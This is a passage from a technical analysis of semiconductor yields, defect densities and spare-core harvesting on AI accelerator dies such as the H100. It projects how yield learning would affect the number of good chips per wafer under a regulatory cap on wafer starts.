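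Tan's 70% figure is hard to reconcile with analysts' estimates from July. LaPedus's *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* reports that John Vinh of the investment bank KeyBanc put 18A's yield at 85%, up from 65% a quarter earlier. TechSpot reported that the research firm BlueFin gave a range of 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm² for mature processes and suggested that 18A was near the lower end. The two estimates roughly agree, because a yield of 85% on a 150 mm² chip implies 0.11 defects per cm². At 0.10 defects per cm², however, a die would have to measure about 390 mm² to yield only 70%. Either the analysts were too optimistic, or Tan's figure describes a larger chip or counts slow dies as failures.

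Yields on a young process also vary widely between wafers. Zinsner acknowledged "a lot of volatility" on 18A, with some wafers yielding much more than others, according to Tom's Hardware. So a yield percentage based on a small batch could be well above or below the factory's average.

Intel's financial results don't show 18A's current defect density. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), from July, Zinsner reported that 18A output had risen by more than 50% in a quarter and that the cost of the company's main 18A laptop chip had fallen by about half since January. He attributed lower wafer costs to faster processing, larger scale and higher yields, but didn't say how much each contributed.

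Reports of the yield of Samsung's SF2 process contradict one another even for the same months. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Starts Exynos 2600 Mass Production, Yield Estimated to Reach 50%* (2025) reports that the yield for a phone processor rose from around 30% in early 2025 to an estimated 50% by September. SamMobile (2026) reports an SF2 yield of around 20% in the second half of 2025. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* cites Korean reports of about 30% in mid-2025, more than 50% in January 2026, 55% in August and nearly 60% in late September.

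Notebookcheck's *Samsung Foundry 2 nm yields improve remarkably with some major caveats* guesses that the chip behind such yield figures measures about 150 mm². At that size, a 20% yield implies 1.65 defects per cm² and a 50% yield implies 0.55, so the defect densities implied by the reports for late 2025 differ by a factor of three.

SF2 also shows that two products on one process can have different yields. SamMobile reported in March 2026 that SF2 yielded 60% on bitcoin mining chips and 50% on the Exynos 2600, the processor in some Galaxy S26 phones. If α is 2, a mining chip with 30% less area than the Exynos would explain the whole difference at the same defect density.

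The table converts the latest reported yields into defect densities, assuming α = 2 and a chip of 100 or 150 mm². The last column applies those densities to an H100-sized die.

| Process | Who gave the yield | Reported yield | Density if 100 mm² | Density if 150 mm² | Yield at 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | Vinh, July 2026 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 48–60% |
| Intel 18A | Vinh, July 2026 | 85% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 35–47% |
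| Intel 18A | Tan, November 2026 | 70% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 15–24% |
| Samsung SF2 | Korean press, September 2026 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 9–15% |

The reported yield of TSMC's N2 is 1.5 times that of Samsung's SF2 on small chips, but would be four to five times as high on a die the size of an accelerator. This difference could soon matter for a wafer cap. Lee reported in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (December 2026) that Amazon and Google, which both design accelerators, were considering Samsung as a manufacturer. A regulator who applied TSMC's defect density to Samsung's wafers could overestimate their output several times over.

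### Which evidence to trust

The best public evidence is a dated defect density from the foundry itself, with the node's age at the time. TSMC chooses what to show and wants to look good, but its audience includes customers who know their own chips' yields and would notice a false chart. Such figures exist for N7 and N5, but the published accounts of the N5 charts don't identify the products or yield formula TSMC used.

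A published yield for a named product of known size would be just as useful, provided the manufacturer defined what counts as a working die. No foundry or chip designer appears to have published one for an accelerator. Results from test chips are less reliable.

Analysts such as Vinh and BlueFin may have good contacts among suppliers and customers, but the press usually reports their estimates without the die sizes behind them. These estimates are reasonable for setting the outer limits of a range, but they shouldn't replace a foundry's own number.

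Press rumours deserve the least weight, however often they are repeated. TechNews 科技新報's *AMD 也下單？* (2026) attributes the 85% yield for 18A to another website, Wccftech, which got KeyBanc's research note from two internet users. A reader who found the figure in LaPedus's newsletter and on both websites would still have only one analyst's estimate. A person calling himself Dr. Kim on X, supposedly a TSMC employee, claimed that N2's yield had improved by 6%. AleksandarK's *TSMC Boosts 2 nm Yields by 6%, Passing Savings to Customers* notes that Dr. Kim didn't disclose whether the gain was on memory or logic test chips.

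### Arriving at a range

An analyst can combine this evidence in five steps:

1. Identify the foundry, the process and its variant, and count the quarters since volume production began.
2. Take the foundry's most recent numerical density for that process and allow 0.01 per cm² either way if someone read it from a chart.
3. Convert any credible product yield into a density twice, once with the smallest plausible die and once with the largest, using the same yield model throughout.
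4. Check the result against an older node's published density at the same age.
5. Keep the lowest and highest credible values, and calculate good dies per wafer for both.

For the N5 family at the end of 2026, the latest public defect density is 0.05 to 0.06, but that figure describes the process five years earlier. A sensible upper end is 0.06, assuming the process hasn't got worse. The lower end is a judgement. A value of 0.03 would mean that TSMC has removed roughly half of the remaining defects since then. With α = 2, a range of 0.03 to 0.06 gives 39 to 48 good H100 dies per wafer.

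N2 needs a wider range because it has no published defect density. Vinh's 90% yield figure implies 0.07 to 0.11 defects per cm², and N7's 0.09 at a similar age falls within that range. Raising the upper end to 0.15 allows for a true yield nearer 80% on a 150 mm² chip. A wafer would then hold between 23 and 36 good dies of 814 mm².

A regulator worried about current output should plan for the low end of the defect density range, while one worried about how much a cap will loosen as yield improves should plan for the high end. If the N5 family is at 0.03, factories already get more good accelerators from each wafer than they would at 0.06, but removing every remaining defect would add only 26% to the number of good dies, compared with 55% at 0.06.

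## Projecting how fast defects will fall

A cap on wafer starts would probably last for years, so a regulator needs to know how defect density will change as well as what it is now. Defect density falls because engineers work to remove defects, and companies decide how much of that work to pay for.

### How engineers remove defects

Inspection machines scan a sample of wafers after important steps. Engineers rank the defects by how many dies each kind ruins, then look for the machine or step that causes the worst ones. That can be difficult, because some defects become visible only many steps after they arise.

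In *Process Watch*, Price, Sutherland and Rathert of KLA, which sells inspection equipment, describe a test for defects added by a single machine. Engineers inspect a bare wafer, run it through the machine and inspect it again, so any new defects must have come from that machine. The three say that the most successful factories often target the "dog tool", the worst machine at a given step. Engineers take it out of production, work on it until it is better than the average of the others, and move on to the next worst.

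Other faults come from the chip's layout. Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes* describes a case at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which was increasing production of 14 nm phone chips. Two electrical contacts in a small, frequently repeated circuit were too close together and sometimes touched, causing more than 5% of dies near the wafer's edge to fail. Engineers traced the short circuits to that spot and changed the mask pattern to widen the gap. Yield at the edge was higher on new wafers.

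Engineers usually test a process change by splitting a batch of about 25 wafers just before the affected step. They process half with the old recipe and half with the new one, run all the wafers together through the remaining steps, and compare the yields.

In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) simulated thousands of such trials to see how often they mislead, drawing at random from the yields of individual wafers at five plants. Factory managers told him that most improvements after a product's first year raise yield by only 0.5 to 3%. With 12 wafers in each half, a trial would miss a true 3% improvement in 18 to 40% of cases, depending on the plant and the product's age. At most plants, a trial would detect a 1% improvement little more than half the time. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, the plant with the steadiest yields would have needed 41 batches,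 and the plant with the most erratic yields would have needed 630.

Those plants are more than 30 years old, and factories control their processes better today. But large dies make trials noisy even in a perfectly stable factory, because each wafer holds few of them. Suppose each half of the batch has 12 wafers with 60 H100-sized dies each, and about half of the dies work. If dies fail independently, chance alone would hide a 3% improvement in 28% of trials.

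Small improvements still add up, since 20 successful changes of 1% each raise yield by 22%. Engineers also have to keep old problems from returning. The chipmaker SkyWater uses software that recognises patterns of defects on wafers. Flakes from an etching machine, for example, form a pinwheel, and the software alerts engineers that a part needs replacing. Recurring problems end sooner when the factory inspects more. Bruker, which sells X-ray inspection machines, calculated that inspecting 30% of parts after chips are attached to their packages would limit one type of failure to about seven days, and inspecting all of them would limit it to two.

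### Which losses fall first

Besides random and systematic losses, factories have parametric ones, which occur when a property such as transistor speed falls outside its permitted range.

Systematic and parametric losses usually fall first, because one corrected mask or recipe can remove a whole class of failures. Random defects come from hundreds of machines and from the factory's air and chemicals, so engineers have to reduce them source by source. Price and colleagues write that a factory near the top of its yield curve has fixed almost all its systematic losses and is left mainly with random ones.

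The shift from mostly systematic to mostly random defects now comes later in a node's life. Andrzej Strojwas of PDF Solutions, which sells yield-analysis software, told Semiconductor Engineering that older nodes had mostly random defects by the time volume production began. At advanced nodes, systematic and parametric problems persist into early production.

A regulator with separate figures for random and systematic losses should project the two kinds of loss separately. If a new mask raised systematic yield from 90% to 97%, the number of good dies would rise by 8% even if random defect density stayed the same.

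### Why improvement stops before 100%

A factory's yield is mature when further improvement is no longer worth the time and money. According to Price and colleagues, makers of consumer chips usually reach this point at yields well below 100%, and then move their engineers to the next node or to cutting costs. Factories that supply carmakers push yield higher, because the defects that ruin chips in the factory also cause early failures in cars, and the chipmaker may have to pay for a recall.

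As defect density falls, each further 10% cut adds fewer good dies. With α = 2, a 10% cut from 0.10 defects per cm² adds 1.8 good H100 dies per wafer, while a 10% cut from 0.02 adds 0.8. For a 100 mm² phone chip, the same cuts raise the number of good dies by only 1.0% and 0.2%, so a factory that mainly makes phone chips is likely to stop trying to reduce defects sooner.

Defect density should therefore level off at a floor above zero. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* reports that N7's defect density fell faster than that of any earlier TSMC node, then levelled off at a similar value. However, the floor depends partly on how much the manufacturer chooses to spend on lowering it. Each good die is worth more under a cap, so a lower floor might be worth paying for.

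### What studies of learning measure

Economists usually study factory learning through costs. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. A long-standing industry figure of 28% for this rate came from a 1974 magazine article and a US government study of average prices between 1964 and 1975.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) made better estimates from quarterly shipments by 32 makers of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from market prices, each firm's market share and an assumed response of demand to price. The learning rate averaged 20% across successive generations of chips, ranging from 10 to 27%. A firm learned about three times as much from making another chip itself as from another firm making one.

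The 20% is a fall in cost, which can also come from faster machines or less labour. Yield alone couldn't sustain it for long. Each doubling would require 25% more good chips per wafer, so a product that started at a 50% yield would reach 98% after three doublings and could not rise by another 25%.

Treating the 20% as a fall in defect density would also be wrong. A 20% fall in density from 0.10 to 0.08 reduces the wafer cost of each good H100 die by 11%, and a 20% fall from 0.05 to 0.04 reduces it by 7%.

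*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studies foundries, which are closer to the case of accelerators. Its February 2026 revision uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported the prices they paid for wafers. The survey identifies the foundry's country but not the company, so the model treats each country as one producer.

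The estimated learning rate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

| Sources of learning allowed | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The differences arise because latecomers such as China entered with lower prices than the pioneers and then cut them slowly. In a model that ignores foreign experience, the slow cuts look like weak learning. Goldberg and colleagues included foreign experience and attributed part of the low entry price to what others had already learned. Even so, they estimate that a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own wafers as from the same number made abroad.

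These results describe the cost of a wafer, but a wafer with 40 good dies may cost the customer no more than one with 30. Contracts can guarantee a minimum yield. One between TSMC and the chip designer Integrated Device Technology required 65% for the first 300 wafers. Above the minimum, the customer bears the risk of lower yields and benefits from higher ones. Wafer prices may therefore not reflect much of the improvement that matters under a cap.

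Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had access to actual defect densities from factories around the world. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) reports from these data that defects fell with higher volume, but that companies could also speed up the fall by assigning more engineers to experiments, especially on parametric defects. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) concludes that learning results from deliberate work and is not an incidental product of volume.

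They also found that introducing a new process slows learning on older ones, because it takes engineers away from them. This could have happened to N5 when TSMC introduced N3 and then N2, though no public data show whether it did.

Factories differ greatly even when they have similar equipment. Leachman and David Hodges, who led the Berkeley project, reported in *Benchmarking Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996) that defect density and other performance measures varied by factors of three to five across 28 factories. Appleyard and colleagues found that factories with a poor start had trouble catching up, particularly on the most advanced processes of the time. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that Samsung or Intel will follow TSMC's curve a few quarters late.

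### Two projection rules

The first rule assumes that defect density decays towards a floor:

D(t) = F + (D₁ − F)e^(−t/τ)

D₁ is the first measured density, t is the number of quarters since that measurement, and F is the floor. The time constant τ is the number of quarters needed to close 63% of the gap between D₁ and F. This rule suits a factory where a steady team removes a roughly constant share of the avoidable defects each quarter.

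The second rule makes defect density depend on W, the cumulative number of wafers processed:

D(W) = D₁(W/W₁)^(−b)

W₁ is the cumulative number at the first measurement. Each doubling of W multiplies the density by 2^(−b), so when b = 0.33, the density falls about 20% per doubling. The density never reaches a floor, but at a constant rate of production each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

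Both rules work better for defect density than for yield, which often follows an S-shaped curve. *Yield Learning Curve Models in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Tirkel, 2013) derives such a curve by giving each process step its own exponential improvement and multiplying the steps' yields. Early on, fixing one step raises yield only a little because many other steps still ruin chips.

The same shape appears if defect density halves repeatedly. With α = 2, an H100-sized die has a yield of 4% at 1.0 defect per cm². Successive halvings raise the yield to 11%, 25%, 44%, 64% and 79%. A straight line drawn through the middle of this curve would overestimate later growth.

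### Fitting the first rule to N5

The two readings from TSMC's charts put N5 at about 0.10 defects per cm² in its first quarter of volume production and 0.055 in its sixth. If the floor is 0.04, the gap above it shrinks from 0.06 to 0.015 in five quarters:

τ = 5/ln(0.06/0.015) = 3.6 quarters

With a floor of 0.02, the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.035, and τ is 6.0 quarters. Any floor below 0.055 gives a curve that passes exactly through both points. The following table shows four of these curves projected to quarter 26, around the end of 2026, and the resulting number of good H100 dies out of 60 with α = 2.

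| Assumed floor | τ, in quarters | Density at quarter 10 | Density at quarter 26 | Good dies at quarter 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 58 |
| 0.02 | 6.0 | 0.038 | 0.021 | 51 |
| 0.04 | 3.6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 41 |

A regulator can therefore infer almost nothing about the floor from two readings. The top row is implausible, since it would require TSMC to keep improving N5 for six years without slowing while launching two newer nodes. The other three rows are all possible. The choice of floor matters much less for the near future. The running example takes about six quarters to fall from 0.10 to 0.05 whether the floor is 0.02 or 0.04.

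The margin of error in the chart readings also affects the time constant, τ. With a floor of 0.04, τ is 2.8 quarters if the density in quarter 6 was 0.050 and 4.6 quarters if it was 0.060.

A third reading would make it possible to calculate the floor. For readings D₁, D₂ and D₃ at equal intervals,

F = (D₁D₃ − D₂²)/(D₁ + D₃ − 2D₂)

The floor would be 0.04 if N5's defect density in quarter 11 was 0.044, but 0.02 if it was 0.035. An analyst can easily misread a chart by 0.01, which is more than the difference between those two densities, so the regulator would need the factory's own figures. Without them, it should run the projection with at least two floors and report every result.

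The power law needs the cumulative number of N5 wafers, which TSMC doesn't publish. If production was constant, the total grew sixfold between the end of quarter 1 and the end of quarter 6, so b = 0.33 and defects fell 21% per doubling. The similarity to Irwin and Klenow's 20% is a coincidence. If quarterly production rose in proportion to the node's age, the total grew 21-fold and defects fell 13% per doubling.

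The two versions give similar forecasts despite their different learning rates. Assuming constant production gives a defect density of 0.034 at quarter 26. Assuming production rises until quarter 6 and then stays level gives 0.038. Both fall between the results for floors of 0.02 and 0.04, so that range is reasonable for planning.

### Whether a cap would slow learning

Under the power law, defects fall more slowly when fabs process fewer wafers, so a cap on accelerator wafers might delay some of the improvement that would yield more good dies from each wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC credits both production volume and product variety for reducing defects. A cap would reduce both.

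On a shared node, accelerators also benefit from yield learning on other chips. Phone and computer processors pass through many of the same machines, and a cleaner machine benefits them all. TSMC (2022) expected more than 400 product designs for N7 and N6 by the end of that year, ranging from phones to radio chips.

If accelerators use a fifth of a node's wafers and a cap halves that amount from the start, total production falls by 10%. With b = 0.33, defect density in quarter 6 would then be 0.057 instead of 0.055. If accelerators used half of the wafers, it would be 0.061. Even on a node that made only accelerators, it would be 0.069, and a wafer would hold 37 good H100 dies instead of 40. If the foundry filled the freed capacity with other chips, total production wouldn't fall.

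Small chips can be better than large ones for testing a change. A reduction in random defects that raises the H100's yield by 3% raises a 100 mm² chip's yield by only about 0.5%. But a wafer holds about 613 of the small chips, so the results are less noisy. In a stable factory, a trial with 12 wafers with the change and 12 without would miss the improvement 18% of the time using the small chips, compared with 28% using H100 dies.

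Phone chips help less with faults specific to an accelerator's layout, or with systematic problems that mainly affect large dies. WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC began giving separate defect densities for mobile customers and for high-performance chips of 250 mm² or more, so the two groups may not improve at the same rate. A cap would slow learning most on a node where accelerators were the first large product. Such nodes may become more common, since SemiWiki reports that wafers shipped for AI accelerators are expected to rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026.

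Hatch and Mowery's results suggest the opposite effect. If deliberate engineering drives learning, a company that can't start more wafers has a reason to assign more engineers to improving the yield of those it is allowed. No one has observed a factory under such a cap, so the net effect is unknown. For an established node used for many other products, a regulator's safest assumption is that learning continues at its usual pace.

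### Setbacks

Smooth curves leave out the times when yield gets worse. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making 4-megabit memory chips, assuming that each wafer cost $1,000. In its second month, the worst process had such low yields that each good chip cost $1,466 more than one from the best process. The difference fell to $9 by the seventh month, rose to $51 in the ninth, and disappeared in the eleventh.

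Moving a process to another factory often causes problems. A production factory may run ten times as many wafers as the development line, which can require changes to how staff calibrate and maintain the machines. Written instructions also tend to omit the experiments that failed, so companies send engineers along with the documents. In the Berkeley data, transfers went better when both sites had identical equipment and when they were close together.

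TSMC is now attempting this on a large scale. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five N2 factories were due to start ramping up production in 2026. According to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*, TSMC says using identical recipes and machines speeds up the transfer. Using several sites also limits the damage from contamination, because a bad chemical delivery or a dirty machine at one factory need not stop the others.

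New variants of a process can also bring back defects. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes N4C, a variant with denser components and a simpler sequence of steps than N4P. Fewer steps mean fewer opportunities for defects, but engineers still have to show that any changed step works in production. A manager in the Berkeley study told Appleyard and colleagues that every new group of process steps "will have at least one major problem to solve."

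A regulator should be especially careful about setting a baseline during a setback. Suppose an established factory has 0.045 defects per cm² and makes 43 good H100 dies per wafer, while a new factory has 0.10 defects per cm² and makes 30. If each processes half of the wafers, the average is about 37 good dies per wafer. Once both factories reach 0.04 defects per cm², the average will be 44, or 1.21 times as high. The established factory's yield would rise by less than 4%, so most of the increase would come from the new factory catching up.

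## Counting dies sold with faulty cores switched off

The yield formulas give the share of dies with no fatal defect, but Nvidia can sell an H100 die that has several. The chip spreads its arithmetic over identical cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The full die has 144 of them, and the SXM5 version, the more powerful of the two H100s Nvidia describes, has 132 enabled (Nvidia, 2022). Nvidia can switch off up to 12 cores that fail their tests and still sell the chip as an SXM5. It switches off 12 even when all the cores work, so that every chip of that model has the same number enabled.

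Selling dies with their faulty cores switched off is known as harvesting. It gives a factory more accelerators per wafer from the start, but yield learning then adds fewer, because many of the defects that engineers later remove would only have damaged a spare core.

### Where a defect lands

Spare cores protect only the part of the die they occupy. Memory, including the caches beside the cores, has its own protection. Sadi and Guin (2020), in *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, write that chipmakers generally handle memory faults with spare cells and error-correcting codes, which store extra bits that let the chip correct wrong ones. Nvidia also leaves whole blocks unused. The H100 die has 60 MB of shared cache and 12 memory controllers, but both versions for sale use only 50 MB and 10 controllers.

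Other circuits, such as the logic that distributes work among the cores or the connection to the host computer, may have only one copy on the die. One defect there can make the whole chip useless.

Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the H100's die area has no substitute. The running example assumes 40%, with the 144 cores sharing the other 60%, which gives each core 3.4 mm². The true share without a substitute would be lower if Nvidia can repair any of the cache outside the cores.

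### The sellable yield

A die is sellable if it has no defect in the unrepairable area and no more faulty cores than the product allows. If defects land independently, the two chances multiply:

sellable yield = P(no defect in the unrepairable area) × P(no more than k faulty cores)

The Poisson formula gives the first factor as e^(−uAD), where u is the unrepairable share of the die. For the second, let n be the number of cores printed and a the area of one core. A core has at least one defect with probability q = 1 − e^(−aD). The chance that exactly i cores are faulty is C(n,i) q^i (1 − q)^(n−i), where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i cores out of n. Adding up these chances gives the full formula:

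Y = e^(−uAD) × Σ C(n,i) q^i (1 − q)^(n−i), summed from i = 0 to k

For the H100 at 0.10 defects per cm², the calculation goes as follows:

1. The unrepairable area is 40% of 8.14 cm², or 3.26 cm². It has an average of 0.33 defects, so 72.2% of dies have none there.
2. Each core covers 0.034 cm² and has a 0.34% chance of being faulty, so the average die has about half a faulty core.
3. About 61% of dies have no faulty cores, 30% have one, 7% have two and 1% have three. Fewer than one in a trillion have more than 12.
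4. The second factor is therefore practically 1, and the sellable yield is 72%.

At 0.05 defects per cm², the sellable yield is 85%. Out of 60 candidate dies, the number of sellable dies rises from 43 to 51, which is a yield increase by a factor of 1.18. The number of perfect dies rises from 27 to 40, an increase by a factor of 1.50. Because the spare cores compensate for almost every defect in a core, the H100 has the same yield as a 326 mm² die with no spares.

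The result depends heavily on the assumed 40%. The table varies that share, and its last column repeats the calculation with clustered defects.

| Unrepairable share | Yield at 0.10 | Yield at 0.05 | Sellable dies per wafer | Yield gain, Poisson | Yield gain, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.0% | 92.2% | 51 → 55 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 72.2% | 85.0% | 43 → 51 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 61.4% | 78.3% | 37 → 47 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
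| 100% (no harvesting) | 44.3% | 66.6% | 27 → 40 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

Each additional tenth of the die that has no substitute raises the Poisson gain by about 4%. The regulator could narrow this range considerably by asking the designer for a floor plan, which shows what each part of the die does.

Harvesting also makes a process's defect density look too low if it is calculated from the share of dies that are sellable. If 85% of H100 dies are sellable, the Poisson formula with the full die area gives 0.020 defects per cm², when the true density in the example is 0.05. Using 0.020 to predict the yield of another chip on the same process would give too high a figure. Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85% for die yield on advanced nodes fits the sellable yields in the example better than the 44% yield of perfect dies at 0.10 defects per cm².

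### What the spares cost

Spare cores take up silicon that could have gone into more dies. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* that spare cores also use power, so a designer can add too many.

In the running example, the H100's 12 spare cores take up 41 mm², or 5% of the die. Without them, the die would measure 773 mm² and a wafer would hold about 64 candidate dies instead of 60. But every core would then have to work, and at 0.10 defects per cm² only about 30 dies per wafer would be good, compared with 43 for the design with spares. The smaller design would give more good dies per wafer only below about 0.014 defects per cm², less than half the lowest density that seems plausible for the N5 family today. Nvidia therefore has little reason to drop the spare cores.

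Liu and colleagues also model spares for the wiring between cores. A router, the circuit that passes data to and from a core, takes up far less area than the core, but its failure can cut off a working core. In their design, each core can switch to the next router in its row. Measures like this reduce the share of a chip that can't be repaired, which also reduces the gain from later yield learning.

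### What the simple model leaves out

Nvidia arranges the H100's cores in 72 pairs, and the pairs in eight clusters of nine. The SXM5 version has 66 pairs and 132 cores enabled, so Nvidia probably disables both cores in a pair when either is faulty. The chip can then tolerate six faults in separate pairs, rather than 12. That is enough at 0.10 defects per cm², since fewer than one die in a million would have more than six faulty pairs.

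Nvidia might also limit how many pairs each cluster can lose, to keep the clusters evenly matched. With a limit of one pair per cluster, the sellable yield at 0.10 would fall from 72.2% to 71.3%, and the yield gain would rise from 1.18 to 1.19.

The clusters matter more for the cheaper version of the H100, which plugs into a standard PCIe slot. It has 114 cores enabled, and Nvidia specifies "7 or 8" clusters for it, so it can use a die with one faulty cluster. Suppose a quarter of the unrepairable area consists of circuits that serve only one cluster. A defect there would make the die unfit for the SXM5 version, which needs all eight clusters, but not for the PCIe version. At 0.10 defects per cm², a wafer would give 43 dies fit for the SXM5 and between three and four more fit only for the PCIe card. At 0.05, it would give 51 dies fit for the SXM5 and two more fit only for the PCIe card. Counting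 both versions, the yield gain is 1.13.

The dies in the PCIe and SXM5 cards may not deserve equal weight in the count. Nvidia's preliminary figures for 16-bit matrix arithmetic are 800 trillion operations per second for the PCIe card and 1,000 trillion for the SXM5.

Defects cluster, so the two factors are not independent. A die from a dirty part of the wafer is more likely to have defects in both its cores and its shared circuits. The correct method is to average the sellable yield over the local defect densities, as Murphy did for ordinary yield. For an H100 with no spares, α = 2 and 0.10 defects per cm², multiplying two separate negative binomial yields would give 47.8% instead of the correct 50.5%.

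With 12 spare cores, this correlation hardly matters, because a die is so unlikely to run out of them. The sellable yield is then close to the negative binomial yield of the unrepairable area alone. It rises from 74.0% to 85.5% when the defect density halves, an increase by a factor of 1.16.

Random defects can't be the main reason for having so many spares. At 0.10 defects per cm², four spare cores would be enough for nearly 99% of dies with no defect elsewhere. Even at 1.0 per cm², the average die would have only about five faulty cores, and 96% of dies would have failed in the unrepairable area.

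Nvidia probably uses the margin for other purposes too. Some cores may work but run too slowly or leak too much current, and a systematic fault can affect the same kind of circuit in many cores at once. The company also has to settle a product's specification before it knows how well a factory will make it. The formula doesn't include these losses, and reducing them would add to the gain from fewer random defects.

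### A published estimate for the GB202

The closest thing to a published sellable yield for a large chip is Tom's Hardware's estimate for the GB202, the chip in the RTX 5090. The full chip has 24,576 CUDA cores (the small arithmetic units inside each streaming multiprocessor), and the RTX 5090 needs 21,760 of them, or 89%. The table separates the calculated figures from the assumed ones.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
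|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 72 | Calculated from assumed dimensions of 31.5 × 24.2 mm |
| Defect density | 0.05 per cm² | Assumed, after a TSMC chart |
| Perfect dies | 47 | Calculated with Murphy's model |
| Partial dies at the edge | 4 | Calculated |
| Dies with a defect | 21 | Calculated |
| Dies sold as RTX 5090s | 55 | Assumed |
| Price of a wafer | $16,000 | Assumed |
| Cost per die | $290 if 55 sell, $340 if 47 do | Calculated |

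The most important number for harvesting, 55, is a guess by the article's own account. If it is right, Nvidia can use eight of the 21 defective dies in its main product, which would raise output by 17%.

If 55 of the 68 complete dies are sellable, the sellable-yield formula, with Murphy's model and unlimited spare cores, would put the unrepairable share of the GB202 at about 57%. A share of 40% would give 58 or 59 sellable dies, so the guess of 55 is plausible, if slightly low by the standard of the running example.

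Halving the defect density again, to 0.025 per cm², would raise the number of perfect GB202 dies by 20%, from 47 to 56, but the number sellable as RTX 5090s by only 11%, from 55 to 61.

Tom's Hardware also suggests that Nvidia might be able to sell every die on the wafer, with badly damaged ones going into cheaper graphics cards. If that were true and a regulator counted every chip sold, yield learning would shift chips from cheap products to expensive ones without raising the count. A count of accelerators therefore needs a minimum performance threshold, or it will include chips that nobody would use to train a large model.

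### Accepting faulty arithmetic units

Some researchers would go further and leave faulty parts switched on. Neural networks can tolerate small errors in their arithmetic, so a chip that sometimes gets the last digits of a multiplication wrong may still be useful.

Sadi and Guin tested this idea in 2020 with simulated accelerators made of many processing elements, small units that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. They studied faults that leave a wire stuck at 0 or 1. They found that accuracy fell by less than 1% with 5% of the elements faulty, using 50,000 test images and image-recognition networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50.

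The damage depends on which digits a fault affects. Sadi and Guin therefore propose sorting faults into critical ones, which corrupt the leading digits, and harmless ones, which corrupt only the last few. A factory would test for critical faults first. It could then sell the flawless chips among those that passed for uses such as self-driving cars, and those with fewer than 5% faulty elements for less sensitive work. It could also switch off individual elements with critical faults.

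They tested networks that are small by today's standards, and only in simulation. A company training a large language model on thousands of accelerators would want each chip to give the same answer to the same calculation, partly so that it can trace errors. So the 5% figure is weak evidence about what buyers of data-centre chips would accept.

Even if customers accepted it, Nvidia would gain few extra H100s. The spare cores already make up for nearly all the random defects that land in cores, and the dies Nvidia loses have defects elsewhere. The method would matter more for an accelerator with a few very large arithmetic arrays and no spares. Google's TPU uses such arrays, called systolic arrays, whose elements pass data to one another in lockstep. Sadi and Guin note that switching off a single element is harder in a systolic array.

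In a hypothetical 814 mm² die, arrays without spares fill 60% of the area. At 0.10 defects per cm², 27 dies per wafer would be perfect. If the maker changed its tests to accept dies with faults in the arrays, 43 would pass. Output would immediately rise by 63% with the same masks and defect density. A maker that had sold only perfect H100s would get the same increase by introducing a version with 132 cores.

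### Better chips instead of more chips

A company whose yield improves can also raise the specification of its chips. Suppose Nvidia sells H100s with 132 cores at 0.10 defects per cm², which gives 43 chips and about 5,720 enabled cores per wafer. The table shows its choices when the defect density has fallen to 0.05, assuming that Nvidia disables cores in pairs and that 40% of the die is unrepairable.

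| Product at 0.05 defects per cm² | Chips per wafer | Enabled cores per wafer | Change in chips | Change in cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 cores, as before | 51 | 6,730 | +18% | +18% |
| 142 cores | 50 | 7,060 | +15% | +23% |
| 144 cores only | 40 | 5,750 | −8% | +1% |

The version with 142 cores gives the most computing power per wafer, but one chip fewer than the old version. Selling only perfect dies would reduce the number of chips and barely increase the total number of cores. Nvidia has less freedom to choose than these figures suggest, because more cores draw more power and some of the 12 spares may be too slow to use.

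Makers face a similar choice with speed. As a process matures, its transistors vary less and more dies can run fast. A maker can keep the advertised speed and accept more dies, or raise it and reject the slow ones. If it raised the speed by 5% and lost 5% of its dies, the wafer would yield fewer, faster chips with almost the same total computing power. Liu and colleagues add that a maker could hold spare cores in reserve and switch them on when others wear out, which would keep the accelerator in service longer.

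An increase in enabled cores between two products doesn't prove that yield improved. For example, Nvidia's GTX 480 and GTX 580, two graphics cards from 2010, both used chips with 512 CUDA cores in 16 groups, made on TSMC's 40 nm process. Nvidia's product page *GeForce GTX 480* lists 480 cores for that card, while Nvidia's 2010 launch announcement for the GTX 580 lists 512.

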